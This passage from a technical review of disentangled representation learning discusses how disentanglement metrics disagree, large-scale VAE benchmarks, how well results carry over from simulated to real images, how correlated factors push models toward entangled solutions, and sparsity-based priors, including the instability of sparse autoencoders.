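The scores also define disentanglement differently. Suppose one latent encodes the cosine of an object's angle and another the sine, as seemed to happen in Higgins and colleagues' model. Over a full circle, both carry the same amount of information about the angle, so the MIG for that factor is zero. But neither latent encodes anything else, so DCI disentanglement and modularity can both be perfect. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) compared models on 3D Shapes, with three runs per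 model. DIP-VAE-II had the highest DCI (0.87) and FactorVAE score (0.996), while β-VAE had the highest MIG (0.17) and SAP (0.22).

Work on identifiability often uses the mean correlation coefficient, which matches each factor to one latent and averages the correlations, much as Manring and Huang did. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested this and other scores on latents computed directly from the factors, so a wrong result could only come from the score. Latents that kept only one of ten independent factors still had a mean correlation of 1, because the score covers only matched pairs. Pure noise reached 0.83 when there were half as many latents as observations, because with so many latents, some will match a factor by chance.

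### Scoring dependent factors

Most scores also assume that the factors are independent. Suppose two yes-or-no factors each divide the data evenly and agree in 90% of observations, and each has its own perfect latent. Each factor has an entropy of 0.693 nats, and its own latent carries all of that information. The other latent also carries 0.368 nats about the factor, because the two factors usually agree. MIG is therefore only (0.693 − 0.368)/0.693 ≈ 0.47, even though the representation is perfect.

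Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, propose two scores that avoid this:

minimality = I(latent; factor) / I(latent; observation)
sufficiency = I(latent; factor) / I(factor; observation)

Minimality is the share of the latent's information that concerns the factor. Sufficiency is the share of the available information about the factor that the latent contains. Both are 1 in the example, because each latent depends only on its own factor and determines it completely. A whole model's score is the average of the best-match scores for each latent or factor.

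They tested the scores on four factors whose dependence they could adjust, and calculated the latents by formula. Under the strongest dependence, the FactorVAE score, MIG, SAP and modularity all stayed below their maximum even when the latents were perfect, while the two new scores, minimality and sufficiency, were correct. Only minimality fell when they added irrelevant variation to the latents, such as a shadow might cause in a photograph. Both new scores still require the true factors, and calculating them involves sorting continuous values into bins, which becomes impractical if a factor or latent has many dimensions.

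Researchers disagree about how a metric should score a latent that mixes two correlated factors. If one latent records two yes-or-no factors, its minimality is 0.50 when they are independent and 0.93 when they agree 99% of the time. Almudévar and Ortega want this increase, because a latent that mixes nearly identical factors is still mostly about one of them. Joshi and colleagues hold that a score should depend only on the encoder, and they consider it an error that the mean correlation approaches 1 for entangled latents of highly correlated factors. Their objection seems right for factors that someone could change separately, because the mixed latent would respond to a change in either one, however rarely the factors differ in the data.

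Physical laws cause a further problem because they can make some factors redundant. Joshi and colleagues use the example of a circuit with a resistor, in which instruments can measure temperature, resistance, current and voltage. The temperature determines the resistance, and the voltage is the current times the resistance, so a model with latents for only temperature and current loses no information. In their tests, DCI and another prediction-based score could detect that a missing factor was redundant if it depended on one other factor, but no score could if it depended on two, as voltage does on current and resistance. A model can therefore score low because it represents the same information with fewer factors than the tester used.

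### More than 12,000 models

In the same paper as their impossibility theorem, Locatello and colleagues compared six methods: β-VAE, AnnealedVAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE, DIP-VAE-I and DIP-VAE-II. Every model used the same network design, had ten latents and was trained for 300,000 steps. They trained each method at six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds for each strength. A seed fixes the random choices in training, including the network's initial weights.

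The seven datasets were dSprites, 3D Shapes, rendered cars (Cars3D), photographs of toys (SmallNORB) and three variants of dSprites, one with coloured shapes, one with noisy backgrounds and one with backgrounds cut from Edvard Munch's painting *The Scream*. These combinations make 12,600 models, but *Evaluating the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Bachem, 2019) gives the total as 12,800. Repeating the study would take about two and a half years on one graphics processor.

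No method was consistently the best. On average over all datasets and scores, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, which leaves 41% for the seed. A good run with a poor setting could often beat a bad run with a good one. The averages hide large differences between datasets, as the results for MIG show:

| Dataset | Method alone | Method and strength | Left to the seed |
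|---|---|---|---|
| SmallNORB | 71% | 88% | 12% |
| Color-dSprites | 26% | 76% | 24% |
| dSprites | 26% | 72% | 28% |
| Scream-dSprites | 45% | 66% | 34% |
| Cars3D | 34% | 59% | 41% |
| 3D Shapes | 20% | 59% | 41% |
| Noisy-dSprites | 11% | 29% | 71% |

These percentages also depend on the penalty strengths tested. Locatello and colleagues fixed these strengths in advance, so some methods might have done better with other values.

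Variation between runs would matter less if one could pick out the good runs without labels. They tried reconstruction error, the KL term, the evidence lower bound and total correlation, but none of these reliably indicated which models were disentangled. They then tried choosing a method and penalty strength on one dataset, where the factors are known, and using them elsewhere. The table shows how often the chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly chosen model, when trained with a different seed:

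| | Same dataset | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different score | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Chance would give slightly over 50%, because ties count as successes. The bottom right cell is the best case for someone with new data and no labels, and this procedure chooses only a setting and can't be used to identify which runs are good.

In this study, all the scores except modularity ranked models similarly on dSprites and its coloured and *Scream* versions, and somewhat less similarly on the other datasets. The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores agreed especially closely with each other, as did MIG and DCI.

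Locatello and colleagues also checked whether the penalties made the latents independent. As the penalty increased, the total correlation of the sampled latents, which include the encoder's noise, generally fell. But the total correlation of the encoder's means, which researchers normally use as the representation, generally rose. DIP-VAE-I was the exception, because it penalises correlation between the means directly. Locatello and colleagues estimated both total correlations by fitting a Gaussian, so these figures reflect only linear correlation.

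A likely reason is that noise can hide the correlation. Suppose the means of two latents have a correlation of 0.9 but a standard deviation of only 0.1 each, and the encoder adds noise with a variance of 0.99 to each latent. The sampled latents then have a correlation of 0.009 and almost no total correlation, while the means have a total correlation of 0.83 nats. A stronger penalty on the KL term makes the means of more latents vary this little, so noise makes up nearly all of the variance in those latents.

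The study has limits, which its authors list. The images were mostly synthetic, every factor was discrete and independent of the others, and only one type of network was tested. Later comparisons have also found that results depend on the dataset. In *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (2025), a benchmark for separating several factors in sequences, β-VAE and a sparse autoencoder sometimes did well but were inconsistent across six datasets.

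### A robot arm in simulation and reality

To test the methods on real images, Gondal, Wuthrich and colleagues (2019), in *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World*, built a closed box in which a robot arm holds up 3D-printed objects in front of three cameras. Their dataset, MPI3D, varies seven factors: object colour (six values), object shape (six), object size (two), camera height (three), background colour (three), and the position of each of the arm's two joints (40 each). They photographed every combination, which makes 1,036,800 images. They also rendered every combination on a computer in two styles, one almost indistinguishable from the photographs and the other simple and toy-like.

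They trained the same six methods on each version, with five penalty strengths and three seeds, for a total of 270 models. Models trained on the simulated toy images could not reconstruct the photographs at all. Models trained on the realistic simulated images usually got the background, camera height and arm position right, but often showed the wrong object.

The choice of method and penalty strength transferred much better than the trained models did. The best setting on the realistic images beat a randomly chosen model on the photographs 72% of the time, and the best setting on the toy images 78% of the time. Both figures are well above the 54.9% in the larger study, even though the scores for choosing and judging were again picked at random. This is probably because the three versions of MPI3D show the same scene with the same factors, whereas a sprite and a car have little in common.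 The small advantage of the toy images may be due to chance, since each setting had only three seeds.

The best models separated camera height, background colour, object size and the two joint movements, though imperfectly. They had trouble telling a pyramid from a cone and olive from brown. Gondal and colleagues suggest this is because these differences change the pixels less.

### Learning from fewer labels

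Researchers wanted disentangled latents partly because later tasks should then need fewer labelled examples. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training classifiers to predict the true factors from the latents. They divided the accuracy after 100 examples by the accuracy after 10,000, so a ratio near 1 means that the classifier was nearly as accurate with 100 examples as with 10,000.

More disentangled models did not reliably have higher ratios. They tended to have higher accuracy on dSprites and its variants, and to some extent on 3D Shapes, but that could just mean that their latents contained more information. The ratio can also be high for a model that performs badly, as with some AnnealedVAE models on the *Scream* images, whose accuracy was poor with any number of examples. The results on 3D Shapes showed some sign of a benefit, since models with higher MIG or DCI learned more efficiently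 when the classifier used decision trees.

This is weak evidence against disentanglement itself, because few of the models were well disentangled. Locatello and colleagues warn that the result might differ for models trained with labels. They also name uses they did not test, such as interpretability and fairness.

Almudévar and Ortega later tested whether disentanglement scores correlate with how accurately each factor can be predicted from a single latent. They trained the predictors on 1,000 examples and compared 36 encoders on each of dSprites, 3D Shapes and MPI3D. With independent factors, most scores correlated with accuracy, sufficiency most closely. With dependent factors, the correlation stayed stable for sufficiency but weakened sharply for the other scores. However, sufficiency measures how much one latent reveals about a factor, so it should predict accuracy from one latent almost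 by definition. The more informative result is that minimality consistently correlated with a separate measure of whether a latent stays the same when the other factors change.

### New combinations of familiar factors

Researchers also hoped that a model with separate latents could handle new combinations. If it has seen red triangles and blue squares, it should also handle a blue triangle. In *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) tested this by removing from dSprites every image with a square in the right half. The training images still included squares on the left and other shapes on the right.

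The researchers needed well-disentangled models for a fair test, so they gave the models some supervision. Each model received two images and an instruction, and had to redraw the first image with one factor copied from the second. The models they then examined typically had alignment scores above 0.95, but when shown a square on the right, these models typically drew the wrong shape, such as an ellipse, in the correct place. The models made similar mistakes with new combinations of shape and colour in 3D Shapes, and of shape and arm position in MPI3D.

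The encoder gave the new images latents close to those of familiar combinations, so the error was already present before the decoder, which had never produced such an image, was used. Montero and colleagues then trained encoders directly on the true factor values, without a decoder, and these failed in the same way.

The models succeeded when the missing combinations involved factors that change separate pixels, such as floor colour and wall colour. A network can learn each of these factors from a different part of the image. Shape and position jointly determine the same pixels, so the network has to learn how they combine. By this standard, a particle's mass and charge are also hard.

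Some earlier studies had found benefits. Montero and colleagues cite studies in which disentangled latents helped later models learn from fewer examples. Watters and colleagues also reported in 2019 that more disentangled models gave correct latents to unseen combinations. Montero and colleagues repeated that experiment, in which the training images showed a circle anywhere except the middle of the picture, and got the same result. But the models failed once the images contained two shapes and only one of them never appeared in the middle. The conflict therefore seems to come partly from how hard the tests were. In the Montero group's earlier work, models succeeded when a single combination of all the factors was missing from training, but not when a whole range of combinations was.

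Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, made this difference in difficulty explicit. In their easier tests, every pair of factor values in a test image also appears together in some training image, so a model that entangles two factors can still succeed. In their hardest test of new combinations, some pairs never appear together in training. They trained more than 5,000 image classifiers with labels for every factor. On dSprites and 3D Shapes, most were nearly perfect on the easier tests but struggled on the hardest one.

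Classifiers with a separate network for each factor did much better. On average, they beat the best ordinary design by 21 percentage points. The table shows how often a classifier got every factor of a new combination right:

| Dataset | One shared network | Separate first layers | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 42% | 54% | 71% |
| I-RAVEN (visual puzzles) | 11% | 66% | 76% |
| Cars3D | 34% | 44% | 47% |
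| CLEVR (scenes of simple objects) | 25% | 54% | 54% |

Size alone can't explain the improvement. Separate networks made the model four to seven times as large, but separate first layers added at most 16%. The improvement is good evidence that keeping factors apart can help with new combinations. But these networks were trained with labels that identified the factors, so the result doesn't show that penalizing dependence between latents would have the same effect.

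In experiments on MPI3D, *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that models handled new combinations of factors better after training on more combinations, but not after training on more images of the same ones.

Large image models may separate factors without being trained with a disentanglement penalty. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) found that DINOv3, OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP represent the factors of dSprites and MPI3D along nearly perpendicular directions. This is weak evidence by itself, because random directions are also nearly perpendicular in a space with hundreds of dimensions. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) still describes the link between disentanglement and generalization to new combinations of factors as unclear, and treats interacting factors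 as the hard case.

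## What happens when the true factors are correlated

The benchmark datasets in most of these tests contain every combination of factor values equally often, which real data rarely do. A disentangled model can fit the data as well as an entangled one when the factors are independent, but when they are correlated, a model with a factorised prior fits better if it is entangled. *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning* (2026) still describes disentanglement under correlation as relatively underexplored.

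### Why the best fit is entangled

Suppose mass m and charge q are jointly Gaussian, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and have a correlation of 0.8, so heavier particles tend to carry more charge. Their scaled sum and difference, u = (m + q)/√2 and v = (m − q)/√2, are independent, with variances of 1.8 and 0.2. Dividing each by its standard deviation gives two independent standard Gaussians, a and b, as the usual prior assumes. A decoder that starts by computing m = 0.95a + 0.32b and q = 0.95a − 0.32b can therefore reproduce the distribution of the data.

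A model with one latent for mass and another for charge can't do this, because the two are independent under its prior. 2.5% of the particles it generates would have a mass more than one standard deviation above average and a charge more than one below. In the data, fewer than one particle in 10,000 is like that. If each observation determines the mass and charge, the disentangled model's average log probability is 0.51 nats per observation below the best possible. This gap equals the total correlation of the two factors, and more data does not shrink it.

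Träuble and colleagues proved a general version, their Proposition 1. It has three conditions:

- The model's prior is fixed and factorised.
- The true distribution of the factors is not a product of separate distributions.
- Some smooth, invertible function with a smooth inverse turns the factors' distribution into the prior.

Under these conditions, the model can match the distribution of the data if and only if its latents are entangled.

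The proof compares the true distribution of the factors with the distribution the model implies. The KL divergence between them measures how far the model's average log probability falls below that of the true distribution. If each latent depends on a single factor, independent latents imply independent factors. The model's distribution is then a product, so it cannot equal the true one, in which the factors are correlated. An entangled model can reduce the divergence to zero by using the function in the third condition.

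When the true factors are independent, as in Locatello and colleagues' theorem, the disentangled solution is one of infinitely many that fit perfectly. It no longer fits perfectly once the factors are correlated. SciNet, a network for simulated physics experiments, avoided this problem because its designers sampled the physical parameters without correlation.

Allowing dependence between factors in the prior removes the penalty on the true factors, but it doesn't identify them, as Khemakhem and colleagues' argument about dependent latents implies. Some models therefore use additional information. *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (2025) gives two examples that model causal links between factors. CausalVAE needs labels for the factors, and DEAR needs labels or an outline of which factors affect which.

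### Thousands of models trained on correlated images

Proposition 1 applies to models that fit the data perfectly. Real VAEs fit it imperfectly, and their encoder noise and architecture also influence the axes. To see what happens in practice, Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models, 2,880 of them without supervision. The unsupervised models covered the six VAE methods from Locatello and colleagues' study, each with six penalty strengths and five random seeds.

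They made pairs of factors correlated by choosing images with probability proportional to

exp(−(c₁ − αc₂)² / 2σ²)

where α puts the two factors on the same scale. A small σ keeps the pair close to a straight line. As a fraction of the factors' range, they set σ to 0.2, 0.4 or 0.7. For continuous factors, this gives correlations of about 0.77, 0.40 and 0.16.

When two factors in 3D Shapes were strongly correlated, two latents typically each encoded both factors. One latent followed the line along which the factors rise together, and the other ran across it, like u and v. The earlier argument about encoder noise may explain why. If both factors change the image equally strongly and in perpendicular directions, their sum and difference do too, so independent noise favours the sum and difference over other independent mixtures.

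To measure the mixing, Träuble and colleagues trained decision trees to predict each factor from the latents and recorded how important each latent was. They then ignored all importances below a threshold. A pair's entanglement score is the highest threshold at which shared latents still connect the two factors. Each score for a correlated pair below is an average over 180 models:

| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation | Median of other pairs |
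|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes: size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.08–0.09 |
| 3D Shapes: object colour and size | 0.29 | 0.28 | – | – | 0.07 |
| 3D Shapes: object colour and viewing angle | 0.25 | 0.23 | – | – | 0.09–0.10 |
| dSprites: rotation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D: the arm's two joints | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15–0.16 |

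The effect is large on 3D Shapes and small on the other two datasets, where the models were probably less disentangled to begin with. A version of the score based on mutual information rose more clearly on dSprites, from 0.14 without correlation to 0.34 at σ = 0.2. Standard scores could fail to show the problem because they are averaged over all the factors, and most pairs of factors were unaffected.

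The results for individual methods suggest that the penalty on dependence contributes to the harm. When size and viewing angle were uncorrelated, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE had lower entanglement scores (0.03 and 0.05) than β-VAE (0.08) and AnnealedVAE (0.11). With correlation at σ = 0.2, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE had higher scores (0.48 and 0.41) than β-VAE (0.38) and AnnealedVAE (0.32).

Entangled latents could still represent unfamiliar combinations of factors. Träuble and colleagues found that a model trained on 3D Shapes at σ = 0.2 correctly reconstructed images of large objects at small viewing angles, a combination with practically zero probability in training. Lines of constant size and lines of constant angle formed a slanted grid in the space of the two entangled latents, and the encodings of the new images extended this grid as expected.

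This seems to conflict with Montero and colleagues' finding that well-disentangled models drew the wrong shape when a square appeared on the right. The kind of factor may explain the difference. Size and angle have a natural order, so a network can extend a trend, but an ellipse on the right doesn't indicate how a square would look there. The detailed evidence from Träuble and colleagues is also limited to a handful of reconstructions from a model chosen because it separated the other factors well.

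### Repairs with labels or pairs

If the aim is only to imitate the training data, encoding height and foot length together as "size" is fine. Träuble and colleagues want to separate them because the correlation may change, for example if a model trained on adults of one sex later has to describe children. They also consider fairness, since predictions of one factor from entangled latents can depend on a correlated protected attribute such as sex.

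One repair uses a few labels after training. Träuble and colleagues identify the two latents that matter most for the correlated factors, fit a linear regression from these latents to the factors, and replace the latents with the predicted factors. In the mass and charge example, the regression would only need to recover mass and charge from their sum and difference. For size and viewing angle at σ = 0.2, 100 labelled images reduced the entanglement score from 0.38 to 0.17, and 10,000 reduced it to 0.15. The repair can fail if the mixture is spread over more than two latents or if a factor has no natural order, as with colour. A nonlinear regression helps in these cases.

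Another fix is to train on pairs of images that differ in only one factor, without labelling which one. The method compares the encoder's posteriors for the two images to estimate which latents have stayed the same, then averages those latents' posteriors across the pair. Models trained this way on 3D Shapes were much better disentangled, and many reached a perfect DCI score even under strong correlation. The pairs followed the correlation, so when a correlated factor changed, it usually changed only a little. Such pairs could come from neighbouring video frames, if only one factor changes between them.

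### Independence among observations with the same label

Even when every factor is labeled, forcing the latents to be independent loses information about correlated factors. Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021) proved in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* that if two factors share information and their latents share none, at least one latent must lose information about its own factor. If each latent determined its factor completely, the latents would share at least as much information as the factors do.

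They worked out a linear example with two Gaussian factors that have a correlation of 0.8. The model sees each factor with some noise added and has to estimate both. The table shows how much of the factors' variance its estimates explain, with the original correlation and after the correlation disappears:

| Training objective | Correlation 0.8 | Correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates only | 91.9% | 87.6% |
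| Accurate, with independent latents | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Accurate, with conditionally independent latents | 90.9% | 90.9% |

If the factors are mass and charge, the first model estimates mass as 0.81 times the mass reading plus 0.14 times the charge reading. The charge term helps offset the noise, but only while mass and charge are correlated. The second model subtracts 0.46 times the charge reading to make its latents independent, which makes its estimates poor even on the original data.

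Conditional independence requires the latents to be independent only among observations that share the value of one factor. Among particles of the same mass, the mass latent must give no information about the charge latent, and likewise among particles of the same charge. Perfect latents for m and q pass this test, since m is constant when the mass is fixed. The sum u and difference v fail because, at a fixed mass, raising the charge raises u exactly as much as it lowers v, so either one determines the other.

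For images, Funke and colleagues train a discriminator much like FactorVAE's, but shuffle the latents only among images with the same label. They tested this on celebrity photographs, using training images in which most of the men were smiling and most of the women were not. An ordinary classifier failed to recognise 49% of non-smiling men, while the one trained for conditional independence failed to recognise 25%.

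The method needs labels for the factors, and the shuffling works only if the factors have discrete values. Someone also has to decide in advance which correlations the model should ignore. A physicist looking for an unknown quantity has no labels for it, so the method can't be used to discover it.

Enforcing independence within each label can also fail when a label covers different kinds of cases. Hu and Chen (2026), in *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations*, give the example of recognising activities from people's movements. The label "walking" includes strolls and brisk walks, and some people rarely walk briskly, so pace is correlated with identity even within the label. Enforcing independence there removes information about pace or identity. Their method looks for clusters within each label and enforces independence within each cluster. On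 seven datasets, its accuracy was on average 7.8% higher than that of the best earlier method. However, it still loses this information if a cluster mixes strolls with brisk walks.

### Requiring only that every combination be possible

Factorised support is another requirement that is weaker than independence, and it needs no labels. The support of a distribution is the set of values that can occur, and it is factorised if every value of one factor can occur with every value of the others. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of cows, which usually appear on grass but could stand on sand. Independent factors always have factorised support, but correlated factors can have it too, as long as every combination remains possible.

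Wang and Jordan (2021), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, reached the same idea from causality. They consider factors that do not affect each other but may share a hidden common cause, such as the genes behind an animal's fur colour and number of legs. They prove that the support must be factorised if no value of the common cause rules out any value of a factor.

The requirement can exclude mixtures if the factors are bounded. In Wang and Jordan's example, one factor lies between 1 and 2 and the other between 0 and 2, so together they fill a rectangle. If their sum is 4, both must equal 2 and their difference must be 0. If the sum is 1, the difference must be 1. The possible differences depend on the sum, so the mixture doesn't have factorised support. For the correlated Gaussians above, the requirement doesn't exclude the sum and difference, because they can take any pair of values,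 just as m and q can.

Roth and colleagues turn the requirement into a penalty. They recombine the latent values in a batch and measure how far each new combination is from the nearest real code. The penalty is the largest of these distances. If the codes are (0, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 1), the combination (0, 1) is 0.71 away from the nearest code. They apply the penalty to two latents at a time because no realistic dataset contains every combination of many factors.

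Wang and Jordan tested a similar measure on image datasets in which they had made the factors strongly correlated. They checked whether it rated the true factors as more disentangled than artificial nonlinear mixtures. It did so in 89% to 99.8% of comparisons, depending on the dataset. Total correlation did so in 86% of comparisons on MPI3D but in only 7% to 16% on the other three datasets. Chance would give 50%, so on those three it systematically rated the mixtures as more disentangled.

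Roth and colleagues trained more than 20,000 models and tested them on uncorrelated images. In their main comparison, correlated pairs had σ = 0.1, or a correlation of about 0.94 for continuous factors. The table gives median DCI scores with each method's best settings:

| Correlation in training | 3D Shapes, β-VAE | 3D Shapes, with support penalty | dSprites, β-VAE | dSprites, with support penalty |
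|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| One pair | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Two pairs | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Three pairs | 0.37 | 0.48 | – | – |
| One factor with all others | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

The support penalty helped in every case, including when the factors were uncorrelated, but strong correlation still lowered the scores considerably. On MPI3D, the best models were trained with only the support penalty, without β-VAE's KL penalty.

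Factorised support alone does not identify the factors. *On Pitfalls of Identifiability in Unsupervised Learning* (Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample to the first version of Wang and Jordan's identifiability theorem. It uses the same kind of remixing that makes InfoGAN's codes ambiguous, and the remixed latents still fill the square. Wang and Jordan then added assumptions about how any two candidate representations can be related, but Ghosh and colleagues replied that it was unclear what these assumptions mean for how the data are generated. Roth and colleagues accept that their method still relies on the autoencoder's tendency to find the right axes.

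The 2025 paper *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* reports better results under correlation. It uses a different kind of recombination, training a model so that mixing latents from different images produces valid new images. On 3D Shapes, the model's DCI score was 0.84 without correlation and 0.80 with three pairs of factors correlated in the same way as in Roth and colleagues' work. Each result comes from only three runs.

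### When a law forbids some combinations

Physical laws can make the factorised-support assumption false. If the particles are atomic nuclei, heavier ones usually have more charge, and some combinations of mass and charge are impossible. A nucleus with the mass of helium and the charge of iron, for example, would need more protons than its mass allows. Mass and charge therefore fill a narrow band instead of a rectangle. A support penalty would penalise a representation that recovers these true factors, and might be lower for one that encodes mass and the ratio of charge to mass.

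The pendulum can violate the same assumption in Simon and colleagues' theorem, and it has a similar problem. For small swings with every energy up to some maximum, the angle and the suitably scaled angular velocity fill a disc. The energy and the phase (the position within the swing's cycle) can occur in any combination, so the penalty would favour them over the angle and angular velocity, although they are a useful description of the motion.

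Matthes and colleagues rely on the factors' separate effects on the observation and make a weaker assumption, that from any possible state, each factor could change slightly while the others stay fixed. The disc satisfies this assumption, but a pendulum with a single fixed energy does not, because its angle determines its speed.

*Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (2022) applies the support requirement to data from interventions. This suits cases where a deliberate change can produce combinations of factors that ordinary observations lack.

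Another option is to recover less about each factor. *On the Identifiability of Quantized Factors* (2023) assumes that the factors' joint density jumps at certain values of each factor, whatever the values of the others. For example, a factory that discards all rods shorter than a metre creates a jump in the density at that length. A smooth transformation can bend the lines along which the density jumps but cannot remove them. A model can learn to straighten these lines into a grid and recover which interval each factor falls in, though not its exact value. This works even if the factors are correlated and some combinations are missing.

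Barin Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement*, turned this theory into a training penalty called Cliff. It encourages each latent's density to change sharply at values that don't depend on the other latents. Cliff outperformed the baselines on all the paper's disentanglement benchmarks. But the theory requires actual jumps in the density, and many physical quantities are continuous and have smooth densities.

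## Sparsity as an alternative to independence

When the factors are correlated, a model can assume sparsity instead of independence. The word covers three different assumptions:

- Sparse activity: only a few latents are active in any one observation.
- Sparse change: only a few factors change much from one moment to the next.
- Sparse influence: each factor affects only a few other factors or outputs.

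A video of a billiard table can be sparse in some ways but not others. Most balls are still at any moment, so change is sparse. Balls affect each other only when they collide, so influence is sparse. But every ball has a position in every frame, so activity is not sparse.

### Few active latents

Sparse coding describes an observation as a weighted sum of patterns from a large collection, called a dictionary, with most of the weights at zero. Suppose two independent factors are each nonzero in 20% of observations, so an observation has 0.4 nonzero factors on average. If the latents are the sum and difference of the factors, both latents are nonzero whenever either factor is. This happens in 36% of observations, so the average rises to 0.72. Minimising the number of nonzero latents therefore favours the original factors.

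Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that under certain conditions the weights and the dictionary are unique, up to natural symmetries, so any method that enforces the sparsity and reconstructs the data recovers them. The guarantee assumes that each observation is a weighted sum of dictionary elements, so it does not cover VAEs, whose decoders are nonlinear.

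Mathieu and colleagues gave a VAE a sparse prior in which each latent has the distribution

p(zⱼ) = (1 − γ) N(0, 1) + γ N(0, 0.05)

where N(0, v) is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance v. With γ = 0.8, each latent has an 80% chance of being "off", or close to zero. A spike-and-slab prior, which Tonolini and colleagues tried at about the same time, makes the "off" values exactly zero.

Mathieu and colleagues trained the model on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, with an extra penalty that pulled the aggregate posterior towards the prior. They measured sparsity on a scale from 0, when all latents are equally large, to 1, when only one is nonzero. The sparse prior made the encodings much sparser than a Gaussian prior did, generally without harming reconstruction, but it had far less effect when the penalty was removed. Trousers, dresses and shirts mostly used different latents.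 One latent changed the gap between trouser legs, and another changed the sleeve style of T-shirts, dresses and coats. These latents are easy to interpret, but the dataset has no known factors to compare them with.

This prior is still factorised, so the impossibility theorem applies to it. With γ = 0.8, the three-step remixing from the theorem turns the latents (2, 0) into (0.98, 0.98), so one active latent becomes two. But it also turns (0.98, 0.98) into (2, 0). Over the whole dataset, the remixed latents have the same distribution as the originals, so they are equally sparse.

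Mathieu and colleagues accept the theorem but reply that the encoder's noise can still make training favour some solutions over their remixed versions. They add that this preference doesn't guarantee that the latents are the true factors.

Sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to split a language model's internal activity into readable features, have a linear decoder, but they don't reliably find unique features either. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B and found that runs with different random seeds shared only 30% of their features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 smaller autoencoders on GPT-2, and a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. Some features almost never reappeared,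 but together they spanned much the same subspace each time, as if only the choice of axes had changed. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found that more data helps. The share of features that closely matched those of an autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens (pieces of text) rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to that of the larger run. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four designs on synthetic data with 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, while explaining about 71% of the variance. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of latents active, recovered 43%, or 99.9% when all features were equally common.

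A sparse prior suits features that can be absent, such as sleeves, but every particle has a mass and every object has a temperature. A model could represent the average mass as zero, but the prior would then imply that most particles have almost exactly the average mass and a few are far from it. Charge fits a sparse prior better if most of the particles are neutral.

### Few factors changing at once

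A factor that is never absent can still stay nearly constant from one frame to the next. SlowVAE, from Klindt, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding*, learns from pairs of frames. It has the usual Gaussian prior for the first frame and a sparse prior for the change in each latent:

p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁) ∝ ∏ⱼ exp(−λ |zₜ,ⱼ − zₜ₋₁,ⱼ|^α)

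With α = 2 the changes are Gaussian, and with α = 1 they follow a Laplace distribution. With smaller values of α, most changes are tiny and a few are large.

If an object moves horizontally by one unit and the latents encode horizontal and vertical position separately, the penalty is λ nats for any α. If the latents are rotated by 45 degrees, both change by 0.71, and the penalty is still λ for α = 2 but rises to 1.41λ for α = 1. A diagonal move would instead have a lower penalty with the rotated latents, but such moves are rarer if the changes are sparse and independent. Averaged over Laplace changes, the penalty is 2 nats per pair for the true latents and 2.12 for the rotated ones.

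Klindt and colleagues proved that, for any α below 2, a model that matches the distribution of frame pairs recovers the factors up to order and sign. The model must use the true values of α and λ, and different factor values must produce different images. The theorem also assumes that the factors are independent in the first frame and change independently, so here sparsity supplements independence instead of replacing it.

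"Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding" measured how the position and size of objects changed across more than 300,000 pairs of video frames, taken from YouTube and a dataset for self-driving cars. The changes were sparse: the best-fitting α was between 0.44 and 0.69 for every quantity, well below the value of 2 for a Gaussian. However, the changes were not independent, since an object's motion usually alters both its position and its apparent size.

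The table compares SlowVAE with PCL, which also learns from the order of frames, and Ada-GVAE, which averages the latents that seem to stay the same across a pair of images. The scores are mean correlations between factors and latents over ten runs. Natural Sprites shows simple shapes that move and change size as objects did in the YouTube videos, and KITTI Masks shows the outlines of real pedestrians.

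| Data | PCL | Ada-GVAE | SlowVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, Laplace changes | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| dSprites, random new values | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Natural Sprites, rounded values | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Natural Sprites, continuous values | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
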